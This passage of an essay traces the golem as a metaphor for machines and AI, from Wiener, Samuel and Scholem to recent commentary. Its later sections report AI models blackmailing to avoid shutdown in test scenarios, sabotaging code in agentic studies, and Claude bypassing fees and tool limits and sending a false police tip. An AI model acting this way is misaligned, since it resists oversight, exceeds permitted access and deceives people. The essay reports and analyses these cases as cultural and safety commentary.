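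Being able to switch off a machine doesn't help if the operator can't see in time that something is wrong. In the 1960 article Wiener compares the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. He also imagines a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. The owner could switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. Rabbi Loew had an easier task, because he could easily see the golem running wild through the streets and could stop it by removing the slip from its mouth.

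Nuclear missiles made the problem urgent. Hong writes that an American president had two or three hours before bombers reached the point of no return. With missiles he had a few minutes to decide, and nobody could call a missile back. Many engineers trusted fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought these devices useful but insufficient, because an engineer can design a safe failure only for a danger he has already recognised.

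Wiener's remedy was to keep a person in the process, which made the book's third subject part of the warning. His main example was translation. One could test two translating machines by having one turn an English text into Danish and the other turn it back, and checking whether an English reader recognised the result. But Wiener did not believe that anyone could write formal rules for a good translation, so he wanted an expert translator to teach the machine and judge its work. He wanted the same for medical diagnosis, where he expected a machine working alone to cause many deaths sooner or later. The remedy requires someone competent to judge, and Wiener pointed out that there were no experts on nuclear war.

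### Samuel's answer

Wiener had written in *Science* that checkers programs escape the fully effective control of their makers. Samuel replied in the same journal on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules.

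Samuel is right that machines have no will of their own, and his criticism of Wiener's article is fair. The article compares machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up running their Roman masters' lives, and it predicts that machines will come closer to ruling people as they improve. A machine with no purposes of its own is unlikely to do so. But Wiener's warning about machines that obey literally applies even if they have no will. In a 1952 paper on the automatic factory, he had already written that the danger lay in machines embodying human stupidity, not in any independent purpose.

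The claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone has put in is true of Samuel's program only in a weak sense. He put in a procedure for finding weights, and the procedure found weights that he did not know. Wiener accepted the weak sense in *God & Golem, Inc.* He agreed that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer had foreseen all its habits. Samuel nearly concedes the main point when he writes of subsidiary intentions. The son's death in Jacobs's story is a subsidiary result of this kind, since it follows from the wish for £200 by rules that the father never examined. The two men hardly differ on responsibility. Samuel traces everything a machine does to its programmer, and Wiener attacks people who hand a terrible decision to a machine to avoid answering for it.

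Samuel didn't change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a comment on the 1952 paper, he wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought that the benefits of computers had shown these fears to be largely unjustified. Those benefits had certainly shown that Wiener underrated what computers could do. But Wiener's warning applied only to learning machines with the power to make irreversible decisions. Samuel singled out the usefulness of computers for storing and processing information, which hardly tested that warning.

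### What the golem does in the book

*God & Golem, Inc.* mentions golems in only two passages, apart from its title. In the first, Wiener imagines a scholar of two hundred years earlier who claimed to make machines that learn or multiply. The Inquisition would have burned him unless he could persuade some great patron that he could turn base metal into gold. Wiener says that Rabbi Loew, who claimed to have breathed life into a golem of clay, had persuaded the Emperor Rudolf of this. He adds that an inventor who can convince a computer company that his magic is useful may still cast black spells without the least personal risk. This joke about patrons probably explains the "Inc." in the title.

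Wiener mentions the golem again only in the last paragraph, where he justifies his title by calling the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". He does not describe the golem doing anything in either passage or mention that it ever went wrong, and he names neither Meyrink nor Wegener. He gives Čapek's *R.U.R.* one sentence, as an example of perfectly obedient servants, even though the servants in the play kill nearly everyone.

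The warning rests on three other stories. Besides "The Monkey's Paw," Wiener uses Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he has forgotten the words that stop it. The third story, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, is about a fisherman who frees a jinni from a jar. It fits Wiener's argument badly, because the fisherman hasn't asked for anything and the jinni, which has sworn to kill whoever frees it, is hostile rather than literal-minded. The 1960 article already contains all three stories, the war game and the danger of being unable to intervene, but it never mentions a golem. Wiener had therefore worked out most of the argument before he used the golem in a title.

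Wiener had known of the golem for much longer. The first chapter of *Cybernetics* lists the automata of successive ages, and the golem, a clay figure that the Rabbi of Prague brought to life with the name of God, represents the age of magic. Clockwork figures come next, then heat engines, then devices that open doors by photocell or aim guns by radar. Wiener calls the idea of the golem sinister, but he doesn't describe it doing anything here either.

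Nobody seems to have established where Wiener found the golem story. *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* (Collet, 2008) recounts that his parents hid from him that the family was Jewish, and that he found out at fifteen, when he overheard a teacher asking his father about their supposed descent from the philosopher Maimonides. He is therefore unlikely to have heard the story at home as part of his own tradition, although his father had published a history of Yiddish literature and may well have owned books that told it. Collet also says that Wiener liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew. She gives no source, and the phrase is suspiciously close to one Scholem used of him in 1965, after his death.

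Wiener's wording points to the Prague legend rather than to Chelm, but not to a particular book or film. Wegener's Loew also performs for an emperor, but he shows him moving pictures and makes no gold, and stories about Loew and Rudolf are older than the film. In one of the tales that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fetch water, and it keeps fetching until the house floods. The story resembles the sorcerer's apprentice, with a golem in place of the broom, and would have suited Wiener's title well. He didn't use it, so he probably knew the legend only in outline.

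American readers could encounter a destructive golem independently of Wiener. Hong quotes a March 1959 *Scientific American* article by the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim about a boy who believed he was a machine. Bettelheim wrote that people who live as robots turn into golems and destroy their world and themselves.

Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, makes the strongest case that the golem matters to Wiener's argument. He knows that Wiener's book mentions the golem only twice, but he thinks it distils Wiener's ideas. On his reading, a golem is dangerous because it is completely obedient. Its master has to foresee every consequence of an order, and each instruction he adds to prevent an accident can cause another. This describes Wiener's machines well, but it fits the golem legends less well, since neither the growing servant in Chelm nor the forgotten slip in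 Prague is a case of following an order too exactly.

Collet goes further and reads Wiener's argument back into the legend. She first tells the usual Prague story, with the forgotten slip. Later, when she explains Wiener's views on delegating decisions to machines, she writes that Loew had given his golem seemingly unambiguous orders, and that disaster followed because the golem could not adapt them to new situations.

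## The golem as a comparison for computers and AI since 1965

In 1965, a year after Norbert Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* appeared, Gershom Scholem compared a computer with the golem point by point, which Wiener had never done. Later writers also compared computers with the golem, but often meant a different golem. Some of Scholem's comparisons fit the computers of 1965 much better than they fit present AI.

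### Golem Aleph

Scholem gave his speech on 17 June 1965 at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot*, the institute's first computer, WEIZAC, began to fail in 1959, and engineers completed its successor in 1963. Scholem suggested the name Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1, to Chaim Pekeris, who had led the WEIZAC project. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the ceremony and explain the name. Lilla, in *Ignorance and Bliss*, dates the speech to 1969, but the National Library's exact date is more credible, especially as its account includes a newspaper page from April 1965.

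The machine performed large-scale scientific calculations. JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, a news agency report, credits it with plotting ocean tides and working to 19 decimal places. Pekeris was already planning a "Super Golem" to forecast the next day's weather.

Scholem compared the golem and the computer mainly by their use of symbols. Rabbi Loew brought clay to life with a name of God, a combination of some of the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. The computer has only two symbols, 0 and 1, and can process anything that people translate into them. Scholem thought the old kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, would have welcomed this simplification. He added that both golems need a source of energy, which is the holy name for the clay golem and electricity for the computer.

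He also granted differences. The computer lacks a human form and, he said, outward beauty. The Prague golem grew when it flew into a rage, while he expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. He doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able to learn, and he congratulated its makers on this ability, in which Wiener had seen a danger.

The National Library's account follows the Prague version of the legend, with the forgotten Sabbath rest, and its golem protects the Jews. But this golem also suddenly grows during its rampage. The growth comes from the older Chelm story, so the account combines two accidents that had been separate.

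Scholem ended the speech with a joke. He said he had complained for years that the institute would not fund his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic and preferred applied mathematics, with its "sinister possibilities". So he resigned himself and told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". This line, which writers on AI now like to quote as a prophecy, shows that Scholem thought the legend contained a warning. In the other passages the National Library quotes from the speech, he does not argue that the computer was dangerous.

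### Rebel, fool and bodyguard

In a 1984 newspaper article, "The Golem Is a Myth for Our Time", the Yiddish novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer extended the comparison from a single machine to the robots and computers of the day. He called them golems because people could now give machines qualities that God had given to the human brain, and wrote, "We are living in an epoch of golem-making". In these lines, Singer treats the golem as an artificial mind and writes about making it, without mentioning an accident.

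Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, quotes both Singer and Scholem but presents the golem as a rebel. Vudka, a film scholar at the University of Amsterdam, mentions Meyrink's novel once in passing, as the most famous literary golem, and takes his story from Wegener's 1920 film. He describes the film's golem as a slave in revolt, who does the chores with growing agitation until "all hell breaks loose", but leaves out the jealous assistant who restarts it. He links this rebel to the killer machines of *Westworld*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

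Vudka also likens the golem's rebellion to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. The comparison is poor because neither Wegener's golem nor the golem of Chelm conceals a plan. By Vudka's own account, the audience can see the agitation building up in Wegener's golem, and the golem of Chelm grows in full view of the household.

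The same film led Arthur Herman to nearly the opposite idea of the golem. Herman reviewed *Like Silicon from Clay*, in which Michael Rosen ties AI to golems and other beings from Jewish folklore. He recalls that he first became fascinated by the golem in junior high school, when he learned about Wegener's film and imagined a strong, silent protector who would drive off bullies on command. Herman is one of the few writers on golems and AI who say how they first came across the figure.

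Other writers have a stupid golem in mind. An essay in the Jewish journal *Sapir* (2023) opens by proposing that "artificial" plus "intelligence" plus "Jewish" equals golem, then concedes that in Yiddish *goylem* can be an insult for somebody with no brains. *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, published in the *Atlanta Jewish Times* about sixty years after Scholem's speech, bases its comparison on that stupidity. It uses a golem that follows orders without common sense as an example of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This golem resembles Wiener's machine that follows instructions literally more than it resembles anything in the Prague legend.

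### Spelled out or trained

Scholem's comparison of letters with digits was accurate for Golem Aleph. Programmers wrote its instructions, and a wrong symbol could ruin a calculation. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, medieval instructions for making a golem contain a similar warning that even a small error in the ritual could have grave consequences.

Rhona Trauvitch, a literary scholar, extends the comparison to AI in Religion News Service's *From ancient Jewish texts to androids to AI*. She argues that the simplest robot and the most advanced one differ only in the sequence of their ones and zeros, much as the living golem differs from the dead one by the single letter that separates *emet* from *met*. She takes her golem from Jewish mysticism, but the article's illustration is a still from Wegener's film, showing the little girl holding out the apple.

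Her statement about sequences is true, but it is also true of a photograph stored on the same computer, so it can't explain what makes an AI system capable. The developers of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write the program that trains it, but not the rules by which it answers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and further training pushes it towards the behaviour the developers want. No short word in the model corresponds to *emet*, and nobody can make the model safe by changing one letter.

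Developers have to influence such a system indirectly and then test the result. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found that some training improved a model's score on a test of misbehaviour without improving its results on separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably worked better, although neither resembled the tests. Written words shape a language model as examples it learns from, whereas a golem-maker's formula works or fails as a command.

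The other great difference between the golem and AI is that the golem is mute. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira recognises the artificial man because he doesn't answer. Vudka quotes Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, who explains that speech mattered because a sage who made a man that could speak would have done something similar to God's creation of Adam. Vudka compares this barrier to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Language models have crossed it, so Zeira could not recognise them by their silence.

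Jewish tradition includes a golem that speaks. In a story Vudka retells, Ben Sira and other sages make a man with *emet* on his forehead, and he implores them never to repeat the experiment. They rub out the first letter and he turns to ashes. Unlike a mute servant, a language model can give such a warning and ask what an order means, so "obedience without understanding" describes it poorly. It can usually work out what a person means by a badly worded request, though it may not act accordingly.

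There is evidence that AI models sometimes disobey. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe cases in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, assisted with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Assisting with fraud might be obedience carried too far, but a golem that only followed orders would never commit sabotage.

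### Growth and the off switch

A golem of the Chelm type grows by itself, and Rabbi Elias waited too long while his grew. Language models get larger because companies decide to train a bigger or better one, release it, and start on its successor. If the result is more than the companies can manage, it will have grown through their own decisions.

The likeness would become much closer if AI systems could improve themselves without human help. Vudka quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly's description of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI smarter than people makes one smarter than itself, which does the same again, with each cycle quicker than the last. Kelly was criticising the idea, which he compared to a religious rapture. In such a process, people could lose control of the system within a short time, like a rabbi who looks away briefly and finds the golem's word out of reach.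 Scholem's learning computer was an early and harmless step in that direction, though he mentioned its ability to learn as a point in the machine's favour.

The Atlanta Jewish Times article asks whether we could turn AI systems off if safety required it, as Loew stopped the golem. A company can turn off a single program on its own computers. Stopping a popular model is harder because many copies run at once. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies.

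Michael Knopf argues in a Times of Israel blog post that unplugging the machines is no longer practical for most people because the technology is so deeply embedded in modern life. This is another form of the Chelm problem, since the off switch still works but using it becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the machines.

A model might also try to prevent its own shutdown. Lynch and colleagues recall experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes one in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the email system of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The situations were invented, and nobody was actually blackmailed. By contrast, the golem of Chelm bends down when its master tells it to, and the Prague golem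 does not bargain to keep its slip, even in a rage. Of the four similarities, the simple off switch is the most misleading, because it could make people think the hard part is noticing the danger in time.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real cases in which Claude did things it should not have done, and sorts them into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported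 in July and September.

One of the forms was for sending tips to the police. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a local police department about a homicide: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty.

Aish's *Stephen Hawking and the Golem* lists three explanations that storytellers have given for the golem's rampage in Prague: it fell in love and was rejected, it had no reason, or Loew forgot to deactivate it. The article likens Loew's lapse to a programmer's error, but an operator's error would be a closer comparison, because Loew wrote the correct word and then failed to shut the golem down.

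None of these explanations fits Claude's workarounds, which look like ways to finish a task by getting round a fee or a limit on a tool. No separate purpose is needed to explain them. Claude was supposed to be working, so nobody had forgotten to switch it off. It had not outgrown its owner, and Anthropic's account describes neither a revolt nor an outsider misusing it, as the assistant misuses the golem in Wegener's film.

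Wiener's idea of a literal-minded machine comes closest to what Claude did. In "The Monkey's Paw" the father gets his £200 as compensation for his son's death, which he would have forbidden if he had thought of it. Claude, too, seems to have pursued what somebody asked for in ways that nobody would have approved. But the father never mentioned his son when he made his wish, while several of the websites and tools already had restrictions in place. A servant that took every instruction literally should have stopped at those restrictions, but Claude treated them as obstacles.

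Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* suggests why a model might do so. In discussing the more serious incidents during tests of hacking ability, it explains that such tests create pressure towards persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If something similar lies behind the October cases, they are closer to Wiener's learning machine, which gets better at whatever earns it a good score, than to the golems of the legend, which don't need this kind of persistence.

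The police tip fits even this explanation badly, because Claude falsely claimed to remember seeing somebody, and a mute servant could not have done that. Anthropic's response did have something in common with the old stories, because it restrained the servant without shutting it down. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

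### Does the story do harm?

One objection to the comparison is that it makes revolt seem inevitable. This is a concern because stories about AI influence how engineers build it and how governments regulate it, according to Vudka, who himself uses the golem as a rebel. People who expect every artificial servant to turn on its master may think only about control and overlook the ordinary accidents and human misuse that cause most of the trouble in the golem stories.

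With language models, stories may have a more direct effect. According to Gulf News, Anthropic investigated why Claude chose blackmail in the 2025 experiment and concluded that the behavior probably originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Tales of rebellious golems would be a small part of such text, and Anthropic did not mention them. But if the explanation is right, a writer who retells the legend as a slave revolt adds a little to the text from which models learn how an AI behaves. The good results with stories about admirable AIs also suggest that stories influence models' behavior.

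Defenders of the comparison can answer that the older sources contain no revolt. Rubin (2013) observes that the Talmudic passage about Rava's artificial man, only twenty-three words in Aramaic, does not openly condemn Rava for making him. According to Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*, which follows Scholem, medieval mystics dissolved the golem as soon as they had created it. Vudka himself looks for alternatives to the contest between master and slave, and cites Isaac of Acre, a rabbi writing around 1300, who credited an artificial man with the highest spiritual capacity. This answer works for people who know the whole tradition, but readers who meet the golem in a newspaper column on AI will usually learn only about its rampage.

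Using the golem as a general warning about runaway machines also leaves out its role as protector of a persecuted community. Yudl Rosenberg largely invented that role, but omitting it still changes the story's meaning. Vudka sees Wegener's golem as a symbol of Jewish otherness that the film presents as a threat, and Gelbin reads Meyrink's golem similarly. Vudka adds that the film also vindicates the Jews by showing their persecution. A retelling that keeps the threatening golem but omits the emperor's decree loses the part of the story that counters the portrayal of Jews as a threat.

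Writers who still find the golem a useful comparison tend to restore its role as a protector. The curator Emily Bilski, quoted in the Dayton Jewish Observer's *What, if not golems?*, thinks the motives for making a golem are as instructive for AI as what the golem does, and she sees benefits as well as risks. Knopf begins with a golem made to protect people from violence, and praises its maker for knowing that even a protective creation could become dangerous. On this reading, the legend is about a trade-off, because Loew has a real enemy and people would also die if he did nothing.

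Keeping the golem's role as protector in the comparison also raises the question of whom a machine serves. In Rosenberg's tales, the golem takes its orders from Loew, the rabbi of the ghetto it defends. The owners of an AI company do not belong to their customers' community in this way. Knopf lists the concentration of unprecedented power in a few private hands among the dangers of AI. A warning about runaway golems does not cover this danger, because it can arise even when the machine does exactly what its owner wants.
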